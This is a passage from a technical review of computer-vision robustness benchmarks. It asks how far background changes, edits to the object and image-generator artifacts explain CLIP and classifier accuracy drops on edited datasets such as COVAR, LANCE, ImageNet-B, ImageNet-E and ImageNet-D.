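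4. It repeats this for every cluster and computes each cluster's share of the total fall, $w_k = \Delta s_k / \sum_j \Delta s_j$. Colouring each cluster by its share gives a heatmap.
5. It compares the heatmap with an object mask from GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts. If the heatmap overlaps more with the background than with the object, the error counts as background-driven.
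6. For errors traced to the object, GPT-4o receives the names of the true and predicted classes and judges whether they look similar. If so, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion, such as taking a chimpanzee for a siamang, which is a kind of gibbon.

For the second step, Agarwal and colleagues write in the main paper that they block attention in every layer of the network, but in the supplement that they block it only in the last. The difference matters because patches exchange information in the earlier layers. By the last layer, the patches on the swan may already carry some information about the lake, and blocking attention to the lake there would not remove it.

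The heatmaps identify regions that affect CLIP's predictions. A standard check replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracks accuracy. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking. On ImageNet, the average top-1 accuracy during this check was 18% with the new method and 25% with the best older method tested. This supports using the maps as a guide to what the model uses, but the classification of errors also depends on the overlap rule and on GPT-4o.

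### Shares of errors and points of accuracy

On COVAR's background set, the method labels 15.6% of the errors of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 as background-driven and 43.7% as fine-grained confusions. The shares are 6.7% and 60.4% on CounterAnimal, and 9.1% and 46.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across the 18 CLIP variants that Agarwal and colleagues tested on the background set, the background-driven share ranged from 14% to 36%.

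These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all the pictures. The model labels 52.2% of the background set correctly, so it gets 47.8% wrong. The two kinds of error add up to 59.3%, which is more than the share of pictures it gets wrong.

Background-driven errors therefore make up 15.6% of 47.8%, or about 7.5% of the pictures. Getting all of those right would have raised CLIP's accuracy by about 7.5 points if nothing else had changed.

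Not all of those errors are due to the new backgrounds, because some would have occurred on the original photographs. CLIP's error rate on the originals must have been about 24%, given that its accuracy fell by 23.8 points to 52.2%. If those errors had the same mix of causes as its errors on ImageNet as a whole, the drop breaks down roughly as follows:

| Kind of error (% of pictures) | Original photographs | New backgrounds | Increase |
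|---|---|---|---|
| Background-driven | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Fine-grained confusion | 11.2 | 20.9 | 9.7 |
| Other errors traced to an object | 10.6 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| All errors | 24.0 | 47.8 | 23.8 |

By this estimate, errors that the method attributes mainly to the background make up less than a quarter of the accuracy drop. The breakdown is approximate because COVAR's 33 classes may not have the same mix of errors as ImageNet on average.

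The same conversion for CounterAnimal gives an even smaller share. Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method traced 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background, which amounts to errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

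The conversion also changes how some of COVAR's other results look. When Agarwal and colleagues altered pictures to show new viewpoints, accuracy fell to 26.1%, while the background-driven share of errors hardly changed, at 16.8%. They take this to mean that new viewpoints lower accuracy without making CLIP depend more on the background. But there were many more errors, so background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 12.4% of the pictures. When they made the object much smaller within an extended scene, accuracy fell to 25.0% and the background-driven share of errors rose to 33.9%, or about 25% of the pictures.

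That last result may help explain CounterAnimal's low figure. Wang and colleagues removed photographs in which the animal took up less than half the picture, and large animals leave little background to mislead a model.

### Errors on the object that the background causes

Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment suggests that the background explains up to 6.5 points of the CounterAnimal gap, while the attribution method traces only 1.4 points to it. The estimates may differ partly because Rubinstein and colleagues used a larger CLIP model, but the methods also measure different things. Removing the background tests whether the gap depends on it in any way, whereas the attribution method shows only where most of the support for the chosen label comes from.

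To illustrate the difference, suppose a model's score for each label $c$ is the sum of an object part and a background part, $s_c = o_c + b_c$. A water ouzel's body gives 5 points to "water ouzel" and 4.5 to "robin". A stream adds 2 points to "water ouzel" and none to "robin", so the model labels the bird correctly, by 7 to 4.5. A lawn adds none to "water ouzel" and 1 point to "robin", so the model chooses "robin" by 5.5 to 5.

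Only the background changed, so it caused this error. But 4.5 of the 5.5 points for "robin" come from the bird, so the heatmap for "robin" would lie mostly on the bird, and the method would classify the error as a fine-grained confusion. A heatmap of the difference between the two labels' scores would identify such cases better, because it would show which parts of the image raised the score for "robin" above the other label's.

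CLIP's results on CounterAnimal suggest that close contests like this are common. On the hard photographs, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 ranked the correct label first 56.6% of the time and among its top five 88.2% of the time, so the correct label was in the top five for nearly three quarters of its errors. Top-one accuracy was 16.5 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, but top-five accuracy was only 6.5 points lower.

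Wang and colleagues also restricted the model's choices to the 20 labels that CLIP confuses most with the right one. This raised its accuracy on the hard photographs by only about 2 points, so most of its mistakes must be among those 20 labels. The result supports Agarwal and colleagues' finding that confusions between similar classes dominate, and it doesn't depend on heatmaps or GPT-4o. But it doesn't show what makes the model choose the wrong class from among similar ones.

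Water snakes may be an example of the background causing errors. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 recognised 73% of them in water and 9% on the ground. It probably mistook many of those it missed for one of the many other snakes in ImageNet, which would count as a fine-grained confusion. Because CLIP compares pictures with text, the word "water" in the label could also help it whenever the picture contains water.

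Waterbirds provides stronger evidence because its birds are cut out and pasted onto scenes of water or land, so a bird's pose cannot depend on the scene. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Its error rate on waterbirds was therefore 29.9% on land and 11.7% on water, a drop of about three fifths.

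Agarwal and colleagues ran their attribution method on CLIP's Waterbirds errors and report an average background attention of only 0.16, compared with 0.04 for a competing method, TextSpan. They present the higher figure as a success, and their method does detect more of the background's influence. But both methods still place most of the attention on the bird, even though the background apparently causes a large part of the errors. This comparison is rough, because the two results may come from different CLIP models and an average attention is not a share of errors. Still, it suggests that a low background-driven share is weak evidence that the background is harmless.

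If Emu2 had changed only the background, the entire 23.8-point drop on COVAR would be an effect of the background, whichever regions the heatmaps highlighted. The attribution results would then describe how the new background lowers accuracy, sometimes by directly suggesting a wrong answer but more often by lacking the context that separates similar classes.

### How reliable are the error labels?

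The overlap rule can also hide errors that come mainly from the background. Overlap here means intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the object fills 20% of a picture and the strongest part of the heatmap covers 12%, of which 8% lies on a railway track and 4% on the object. The overlap with the background is 8/84, or 0.10, and the overlap with the object is 4/28, or 0.14. Under the rule, this error counts as coming from the object, although two thirds of the highlighted area is track. The bias gets stronger as the object gets smaller, because a small highlighted area always has a low overlap with a large background.

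The masks create a further bias in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues prompt GroundedSAM with the class name and the words "foreground objects", so the mask includes other prominent things in the picture. This makes sense for a photograph in which CLIP labels a bucket instead of the animal next to it, but COVAR's settings include a living room and a crowded market. Suppose CLIP labels a chimpanzee in the living room "studio couch". The couch is part of the new background, but the mask may include it, and the error would then count as traced to an object. On real ImageNet photographs, GroundedSAM's masks have an average overlap of 0.93 with human annotations, but this doesn't show whether furniture should count as foreground in an edited scene.

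The labels CLIP gave most often in each setting suggest some direct influence from the background. On railway tracks, the most common labels were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", and in the desert the most common was "Arabian camel". Agarwal and colleagues see these as strong associations between scenes and objects. But camels and electric locomotives are among COVAR's 33 classes and appear in every setting, so some of these answers were right or nearly right, and a count of wrong answers alone would be better evidence.

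GPT-4o's judgements are another weak point, because it is given only the two class names and can't tell whether the animal in a particular picture was hard to identify. If CLIP labels a chimpanzee "siamang", the error counts as a fine-grained confusion whether the picture is clear or blurred. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to judge the heatmaps and the edited pictures, but not GPT-4o's answers. Mistakes by GPT-4o would not affect the background-driven share, since they only move errors between the two kinds traced to an object.

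Some of the fine-grained confusions may have come from Emu2's changes to the object rather than from the new background. Because Emu2 redraws the object, it could slightly alter a lizard's scales or a bird's breast and make the animal look like a related species. The 41 participants rated how well the edits preserved the main object at 4.86 out of 5 on average, which makes gross damage unlikely. But someone who recognizes a lizard may not notice that it no longer looks like an alligator lizard.

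## Does the edit damage the object it is meant to keep?

When a classifier mislabels an edited photograph of a lizard, the cause may be the new background or changes the edit made to the lizard's scales. Much of the evidence on this comes from LANCE, a method that edits a photograph by rewriting its caption. Its developers concluded that the image generator did not cause the drop in accuracy, but a second team concluded that the generator had distorted the objects.

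### LANCE's results and its round-trip control

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their context, including dog sled, howler monkey and sunglasses. They measured top-1 accuracy on the original photographs, on reconstructions generated from the original captions, and on 781 edited pictures.

| Model | Original (%) | Reconstructed (%) | Edited (%) | Drop after editing |
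|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 | 8.0 |

The edited pictures mix all five kinds of caption change, though background changes shifted the models' confidence most. With so few pictures, the standard error of each drop is roughly 2 points, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

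The reconstructions, which serve as the round-trip control, reduce accuracy by almost nothing. Prabhu and colleagues take this as proof that the generation process did not cause the drop. The result is good evidence that encoding and regenerating a picture does little harm on these classes. But background edits reuse less of the original picture's layout than the control does, so they can alter an object that the reconstruction left intact.

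The 15 people who rated a sample of LANCE's edits also judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures, and for 93% of those with new backgrounds. The pictures whose labels no longer fitted could explain some or all of the accuracy drops, which are only 4 to 8 points. ConvNeXt labelled 85% of the originals correctly, so if it failed on every such picture, those 5% would lower its accuracy by about 4.3 points, which is its whole drop. For CLIP, the same calculation gives 2.8 points of its 8-point drop.

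This is a worst case, because the ratings cover only 50 pictures and one doubtful rater does not make a label wrong. But some labels were certainly wrong. One edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Another turned a howler monkey purple, so its label is debatable and it looks unlike any real howler monkey. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much.

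### Classifying the object without its background

Malik and colleagues used LANCE to edit the backgrounds of their own 1,000 photographs. They then blanked out the background in both the original and edited versions and ran seven supervised classifiers on what remained.

| Average accuracy (%) | Original | LANCE edit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.71 | 85.38 | 12.3 |
| Background blanked out | 84.35 | 71.57 | 12.8 |

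If LANCE had changed only the background, the blanked pictures would have been identical and the second drop would have been zero. Instead, all seven networks lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 11.0 points for a small vision transformer to 15.3 for ResNet-50. Malik and colleagues base their objection to LANCE on this result.

The test shows that the object's part of the picture changed enough to affect classification. It doesn't show that object damage explains all 12 points lost on the whole pictures, even though the two drops are nearly equal. Blanking the background already lowers accuracy on the original photographs by 13 points, so many of the cut-outs must be borderline cases. A model may still recognize a slightly deformed beetle in a full picture, where the leaves help identify it, but misclassify the same beetle on a blank background.

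Malik and colleagues don't say whether they drew new masks for the edited pictures. If they reused the old ones, and an animal had moved a little in the edit, the mask would miss part of its body and include a strip of background. Accuracy would then fall even if the edit hadn't damaged the animal.

ResNet-50 lost 12.4 points on these whole pictures, about twice its loss in the original LANCE study. One likely reason is that Malik and colleagues edited only backgrounds. Another is that their filter left almost no pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong before editing, so the edits could correct very few errors.

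A more direct way to separate the two causes is to paste the original object back into the edited picture. Suppose a model's accuracy is $a$ on the originals, $b$ on the edited pictures and $c$ on the edited pictures with the original object restored. Then

$$a - b = (a - c) + (c - b)$$

where $a - c$ is the effect of the new background, including any seam, and $c - b$ is the effect of changes to the object. This works only if the object has stayed in place, so it would exclude many LANCE edits. It would suit latent inpainting, the method Malik and colleagues used for ImageNet-B. They published no blanked-background test of those images, so how much of their own accuracy drop comes from altered objects is an open question.

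### What the autoencoder does to fine detail

Latent inpainting can alter an object even when the mask is perfect, because the whole picture passes through the encoder and decoder. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain the loss with a standard identity. If $x$ is the picture and $z$ its latent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)]$$

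A decoder trained to minimise squared error produces roughly $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, the average of all the pictures that share a latent. This average loses any variation the latent didn't record, which at eightfold compression in each direction is mostly fine detail. Real autoencoders also train on other objectives, so the argument is approximate, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in a picture.

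The argument depends on the lost detail being camera noise, which no classifier needs. But scales and feather patterns are also fine detail that could be lost, and some of ImageNet's lizard and bird classes differ in little else.

Nebioglu and colleagues measured the damage in regions that inpainting should have left unchanged. Encoding and decoding without inpainting produced 97.3% of the change in the balance of coarse and fine detail in those regions. In one example, the mask covered a person's nose, but the eye was distorted. In a typical inpainted picture, 43% of the pixel change lay outside the edited area. That share would probably be smaller in a background test, because their edits were usually small and left a large area to preserve.

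Newer autoencoders reconstruct the preserved region more accurately. On the scale used by Nebioglu and colleagues, the error in that region was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for its larger successor SDXL and 1.63 for FLUX.1 Fill, which stores 16 numbers per latent position instead of four. It was zero for RePaint, which works on pixels. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) reports that reconstruction errors tend to be larger in small regions that show rare objects. Its method avoids these errors by copying the original pixels back.

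The blur probably matters little for most classes. LANCE's reconstructions also went through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and the four models lost at most 0.4 points on them. But howler monkeys and dog sleds are easy to tell from most other things without fine detail, so that result may not hold for closely related lizards.

The new background can also affect how the decoder renders the object. In *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, Bradbury and Zhong (2025) changed the latents of FLUX's autoencoder one position at a time and measured which pixels changed. In 256×256 images, half of the change typically lay within about 16 pixels of the corresponding point in the image, and 90% lay within about 105 pixels. New background latents can therefore slightly alter an object whose own latents are unchanged. A round-trip control misses this effect because it keeps the old background.

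Bradbury and Zhong also compared the usual blending of latents with a direct blend of pixels. With sharp-edged masks, the typical difference across the picture was about 10 grey levels out of 255, and the difference was greatest at the edge of the mask. Errors near the edge were about a quarter larger for thin masks. A mask at one eighth of the original resolution cannot follow an insect's leg three pixels wide.

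Colours can also shift. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) describes colour jumps where the preserved and generated regions meet after latent blending. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) addresses this by retraining the decoder to match the colours of the preserved region.

### Measured error on a fixed object

Jia and colleagues compared several ways of giving a fixed object a new background. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 92 bedroom photographs, with the bed as the object. Foreground error is the root-mean-square pixel difference inside the mask. Boundary roughness measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in a narrow band around the outline.

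| Method | Foreground error | Boundary roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion and reconstruction, no edit | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Object's inverted noise kept, random noise elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.023 |
| SDEdit, original object pasted back | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| Coupled noise, 10 optimisation steps | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| Coupled noise, 100 optimisation steps | 0.05 | 0.013 |

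SDEdit adds noise to a photograph and then removes it, guided by a text prompt. Jia and colleagues' coupled-noise method adjusts the starting noise until the generated bed resembles the original.

Just inverting a photograph to noise and reconstructing it gave an error of 0.09, higher than the error from inpainting. LANCE also relies on inversion, but it adds a correction step that these reconstructions lacked. Pasting kept the bed almost exactly but left the roughest boundary. Coupled noise gave the smoothest boundary, but a real bed has a visible edge, so smoother isn't always better. More optimisation steps preserved the bed better but made the backgrounds less varied.

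The inpainting result is the closest available estimate of object error in ImageNet-B, which was also made with a Stable Diffusion inpainting model using 20 denoising steps. The estimate is rough because the text guidance was much weaker and a bed in a new bedroom is an easier case than a bird in front of a vivid red background.

Pixel error is also a poor measure of whether an object is still recognisable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole bird by 0.05 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.05. Repainting 2% of the bird by 0.35 gives about the same error, because $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.35^2} \approx 0.05$. The brighter bird is still recognisable as the same species, but the repainted one might not be if the 2% covers its beak. Shifting the bird by two pixels without otherwise changing it could give a larger error than either edit.

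### Masks, outlines and extra objects

A wrong mask can bias a test in either direction. If it leaves out a bird's tail, errors caused by the missing tail are wrongly attributed to the background. If it includes some of the original background, the test understates background sensitivity. Pasting the original object back in cannot restore the tail, because the paste uses the same mask.

An edit that removes a dog's shadow can make the dog appear to float, even if every pixel of the dog is unchanged. Measuring pixel error inside the mask cannot detect this, nor can classifying the dog with the background removed.

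Generators also extend objects past their outlines. An inpainting model learns to fill a hole so that it fits the surrounding picture, so when part of a sofa borders the hole, the model may fill the hole with more of the sofa. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this object expansion and introduces a measure of it. The paper also adapts a model to treat the object as complete, which reduces expansion by a factor of 3.6 on average compared with an existing method.

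Malik and colleagues published figures that suggest how often the edit damages the object in ImageNet-B. They ran their segmentation model again on the edited pictures and measured the overlap between the new and old masks, where 1 means the two masks are identical.

| Background prompt | Overlap of at least 0.8 (% of pictures) | Overlap below 0.2 (% of pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 89.7 | 1.7 |
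| Texture | 91.0 | 2.1 |
| Caption | 69.6 | 5.7 |
| Class name | 64.9 | 8.1 |

Malik and colleagues present these figures as a test of the segmentation model, and some of the mismatches must be the model's mistakes. But the outlines changed most often with prompts that always or usually name the object, which could lead the generator to enlarge the object or draw a second one.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They blanked out the object and tested CLIP models on the background alone. The models named the missing object in 20.1% of the original photographs, 24.6% of those with caption backgrounds, 34.6% of those with class-name backgrounds and 6.3% of those with plain colours. Backgrounds generated from the class name contain evidence of the class, which probably explains why they raised CLIP's accuracy. Caption backgrounds also contain such evidence, though less of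 it, so the 6 to 8 points lost on them may understate the effect of a new scene.

The background may also contain an object that fits a different label, such as a couch in a living room, and a model that names it is marked wrong despite correctly describing part of the picture. Malik and colleagues looked through the pictures with coloured backgrounds that a strong EVA-CLIP model still got wrong, and attributed most of the errors to confusing patterns rather than added objects. Added objects could be a bigger problem in kitchens and markets, which are full of things on ImageNet's list. Annotators could solve this by listing every ImageNet object in each picture, so that naming any of them wouldn't count as a mistake.

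### Automatic and human checks of the edits

Software can reject some bad edits before anyone tests a model on them. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, check edits that are meant to change an object and leave its surroundings alone. A detector and a segmentation model find the target region $M$, and the program enlarges it slightly and lines up the two pictures. It sets $\Delta(p)$ to 1 for each pixel $p$ whose colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably, and to 0 otherwise. It then computes the changed share inside and outside the region:

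$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\Delta(p), \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\bar{M}|}\sum_{p \notin M}\Delta(p)$$

where $\bar{M}$ is the rest of the picture. An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. The program retries a failed edit once, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and discards the rest.

On 128 edits, the automatic check agreed with one human annotator 89.8% of the time and with the other 95.3% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. These rates don't show how many bad edits the check catches, because if nearly all the edits were good, a program that approved everything would agree with the annotators almost as often.

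A background test would need to reverse the check, allowing little change inside the object and requiring a large change outside it. The 30% allowance would then be far too high, since an edit could remove a bird's head and still pass. A stricter limit would catch that but still miss a small change to the beak. The alignment step is useful when the whole picture has shifted slightly, but it bends the edited picture to fit the original and could hide a real change in the object's shape. Discarding failed edits also favours objects that the editor handles easily, so the remaining pictures may not represent the original set.

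People can notice damage that pixel measures miss, but the task is too easy if they are told the label. A harder test would show raters the original and edited versions of the object without the background, and have them choose between the correct class and its closest lookalikes. The difference in accuracy between the two versions would estimate the damage to the object. For lizards and small birds, the raters would need to be able to tell the species apart in the original photographs.

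## Do traces of the generator cause the failures?

A background edit can leave every pixel of a lizard intact but add unintended traces to the rest of the image. The generated leaves may be slightly too smooth or carry a faint pattern from the decoder, and a classifier could react to those traces rather than to the new scene. On ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds, such traces seem to explain a small part of the accuracy drop for supervised classifiers and about a third of it for CLIP. They probably explain less of the larger drops on ImageNet-B, although the evidence there is less direct.

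### The round trip on ImageNet-E

ImageNet-E's round-trip control (λ = 0) keeps the original animal, so any traces of the generator should be in the background. Li and colleagues called the resulting loss of accuracy negligible. The table compares this loss with the drop on the busier backgrounds (λ = 20).

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, round trip | Drop, busier | Difference | Round trip as share of drop |
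|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 11.38 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.96 | 0.66 | 13.62 | 12.96 | 5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 95.38 | 0.83 | 8.43 | 7.60 | 10% |
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | 4.88 | 15.28 | 10.40 | 32% |
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.61 | 4.35 | 14.46 | 10.11 | 30% |
| Zero-shot CLIP RN50x64 | 85.66 | 4.77 | 10.79 | 6.02 | 44% |
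| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 93.68 | 2.17 | 11.83 | 9.66 | 18% |

"Negligible" fairly describes the effect of the round trip on most supervised classifiers. The 14 in the main comparison lost 0.7 to 2.1 points. But the nine zero-shot versions of CLIP lost 3.2 to 6.0 points, which is too much to call negligible and, with 4,352 photographs, too much to explain by chance.

The control matters most for comparisons between models. On the busier backgrounds, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 6.9 points more than the supervised network with the same architecture. After subtracting each model's loss from the round trip alone, the difference is 2.8 points. More than half of CLIP's apparent extra background sensitivity therefore came from the round trip, which involves no new background.

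The weakness may lie more in zero-shot labelling than in CLIP's image features. Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on labelled ImageNet photographs, with no generated images, cut its round-trip loss from 4.9 to 2.2 points. That is close to the loss of ResNet-50, which has similar accuracy on the original images. In zero-shot CLIP, the top label probably often scores only slightly above the next, so a small disturbance can change the prediction. Fine-tuning reduced the rest of the drop much less, from 10.4 to 9.7 points.

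The adversarially trained ResNet-50 provides the best evidence against traces as the main cause. It was trained to ignore tiny pixel changes, and it lost only 0.7 points on the round trip, even though its original accuracy was about as low as CLIP's. It still lost 13.6 points on the busier backgrounds, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. So a network that hardly responds to the processing can still lose just as much accuracy when the background changes.

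### Why subtraction is only approximate

In the table, CLIP ViT-B/16 labelled 75.1% of the round-trip pictures correctly and 64.7% of the pictures with busier backgrounds, a drop of 10.4 points beyond any caused by processing alone. Attributing this drop to the new background requires further assumptions.

The round trip may change the background slightly because the network redraws its fine detail. A particular kind of coral, for example, might become generic coral. If CLIP had used that coral to identify the fish, some of the 4.9 points would reflect real background sensitivity, and subtracting them all would understate it.

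Guidance can cause an error in the other direction. Guiding a scene towards complexity could add unnatural texture that never appears at λ = 0. The subtraction would then leave some of the generator's traces in the estimate.

The two effects may also not be additive. Suppose traces alone would make a model fail on 5 of 100 pictures, and a busier scene alone on 12. If the 5 are among the 12, accuracy on the edited set drops by 12 points, and subtracting 5 for the traces leaves 7 for the background instead of the correct 12. If some pictures fail only when both are present, the drop might be 20 points, and the same subtraction would give 15.

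The accuracy lost to processing also depends on the photographs. On the larger, clearer objects that Malik and colleagues selected, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 3.2 points on the busier backgrounds, less than it lost on the round trip alone in the original benchmark. The generator's traces may lower accuracy mostly on pictures with small or unclear animals, where CLIP was already unsure. Prabhu and colleagues' round trip for LANCE lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but they used a different generator and 15 classes, so their result can't be used to estimate the loss on ImageNet-E.

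### What the distribution checks can detect

Li and colleagues also checked whether their edited pictures still resemble ImageNet. Their most familiar measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image classifier called Inception computes for two sets of pictures. If the sets have mean features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

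$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

ImageNet-E's distance from ImageNet is 15.57, less than half of ImageNet-9's 34.99, so ImageNet-E is unlikely to have traces as obvious as visible seams. But the 15.57 was measured on the set with random backgrounds from other photographs, so it doesn't describe the busier backgrounds or the round trip. Part of the distance may also come from ImageNet-E's choice of animals. Measuring the distance between the unedited animal photographs and ImageNet would show how much.

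An average over a whole set can also hide damage to a few pictures. If every picture's features moved 4 units in the same direction, the first term of the distance would grow by 16. If only one picture in twenty did, the mean would shift by 0.2 and that term would grow by 0.04. CLIP's net loss on the round trip is about one picture in twenty.

Another check used two scores that are meant to pick out individual unusual pictures, Energy and GradNorm. Energy combines a classifier's scores $s_c$ for all the labels into

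$$\log \sum_c e^{s_c}$$

which is high when the classifier responds strongly to something. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's parameters would have to change to turn its answer into an even spread over all labels. The edited pictures scored much like ImageNet on both, but a confident mistake can pass this test. A picture that scores 10 for "goldfish" and 4 for "tench" has exactly the same Energy as one that scores 4 for "goldfish" and 10 for "tench". A trace that swapped the two labels would leave no mark on the score.

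Li and colleagues' last check was batch-norm adaptation. Many convolutional networks rescale their internal signals with averages from the training photographs. Adaptation replaces these with averages from the test pictures, which usually raises accuracy on pictures with a uniform disturbance such as added noise. It barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which went from 79.34% to 79.33% on the busier backgrounds and from 76.15% to 76.13% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that no uniform shift is hurting ResNet-50. It is only weak evidence against traces in a few places, such as along the animal's outline, and it doesn't apply to CLIP's vision transformers, which have no batch-norm layers.

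Li and colleagues see further support in the results of fine-tuned CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP beats the fine-tuned version on several collections that differ from ordinary photographs, for example by 77.6% to 65.0% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The fine-tuned version wins on ImageNet itself and on ImageNet-E, where it leads by 77.2% to 62.1%. This places ImageNet-E closer to photographs than to paintings, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect from generator traces. Fine-tuned CLIP was already almost 14 points ahead on the unedited animals, so traces that lowered its accuracy by 5 points would not reverse the lead.

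### When generated backgrounds raise accuracy

In one ImageNet-B condition, Malik and colleagues prompted the inpainting model with only the class name, such as "a picture of a goldfish", and the processing did not reduce CLIP's performance overall. The table reports results on all 5,505 photographs for the two transformers trained on restyled images, and on the subset of 1,000 for the other models.

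| Models | Original accuracy (%) | Class-name background (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven supervised classifiers | 97.71 | 94.70 | −3.01 |
| Two transformers trained on restyled images | 89.21 | 87.35 | −1.86 |
| Seven CLIP models | 77.43 | 81.59 | +4.16 |
| Seven EVA-CLIP models | 91.74 | 91.66 | −0.08 |

Malik and colleagues suggest that CLIP gained because the generator encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. A background generated from the word "goldfish" would then match what CLIP associates with that word. This is plausible, since the class-name backgrounds did contain more evidence of the missing object than the original ones. But the generator, Stable Diffusion 2, uses a text encoder from OpenCLIP, which was trained separately from the OpenAI models in the test. The explanation therefore requires both to have learned similar associations with "goldfish".

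Selection may explain more of the contrast. The selection process used the seven supervised classifiers and favored photographs that they usually got right. Suppose a classifier is right about 94% of the time on pictures of a certain difficulty, but scores 98% on a set selected to contain mostly pictures it got right. On new pictures of the same difficulty, its score would fall back to about 94%, even if the generator left no traces. CLIP had no part in the selection, so its score was not inflated in this way and would not drop for this reason.

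If sharing a kind of text encoder were enough to raise accuracy, EVA-CLIP should have gained too, but on average it did not. Across both families, the change follows the original accuracy quite closely. CLIP's ResNet-50 started at 70.7% and gained 5.9 points, CLIP ViT-L/14 started at 87.8% and gained 1.0, and the strongest EVA-CLIP model started at 94.6% and lost 1.2. Models with more errors had more to gain from a helpful background. The two transformers trained on restyled images lost 1.9 points even though they were not used in the selection. They may find the same photographs easy as the classifiers used for selection, because they were trained on versions of the same ImageNet pictures. Selection and room for improvement probably explain most of the contrast between CLIP and the supervised models, though the text encoder may also give CLIP a small advantage.

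Whatever its cause, the gain limits how much harm the processing can do. The processing is the same for every prompt, so traces common to all the prompts can't explain why CLIP lost 12 points more with colours than with captions. But the generator might leave more traces when it paints an unusual scene, such as a vivid red background, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out traces as a cause.

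Changing the class descriptions gives similar evidence, because it leaves the pictures unchanged. Adding the colourful background to the descriptions recovered about three fifths of the largest EVA-CLIP model's loss, even though any traces of the generator were still in the pictures. Those traces might account for some of the remaining loss.

CLIP also does well on fully generated images. It correctly labelled 96% of the background images in ImageNet-D's pool before Zhang and colleagues selected the failures, so a generated look alone does not stop it from recognising household objects.

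### Training on generated pictures

If a network fails because generated pictures look unfamiliar, training it on such pictures should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet together with generated images that the surrogate models had classified correctly. They compared it with networks that got either no extra data or additional ImageNet photographs.

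| Extra training data | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The training and test pictures came from the same pool, so the network may have learned how Stable Diffusion usually draws a plunger, including its shape and angle, along with any invisible traces the generator leaves. But the same pictures also showed plungers in many unusual places, which could have taught the network to rely less on the background.

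ObjectNet helps separate the two explanations because it consists of real photographs, which have no generator traces. Training on the generated images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 4.6 points, and training on the extra ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.3. The generated images therefore helped the network recognise real objects, but their advantage over the extra photographs was only 1.3 points, compared with 17.5 on ImageNet-D. This suggests that familiarity with the generator explains a good part of the gain on ImageNet-D. It doesn't show how much, because ObjectNet also has odd rotations and viewpoints, so even a network that had learned to ignore backgrounds would fail on many of its pictures.

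Zhang and colleagues also found that a ConvNeXt did better on ImageNet-D, especially on the background images, after pretraining on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs. It improved without training on the generator's images, so such training can't be the only thing that helps.

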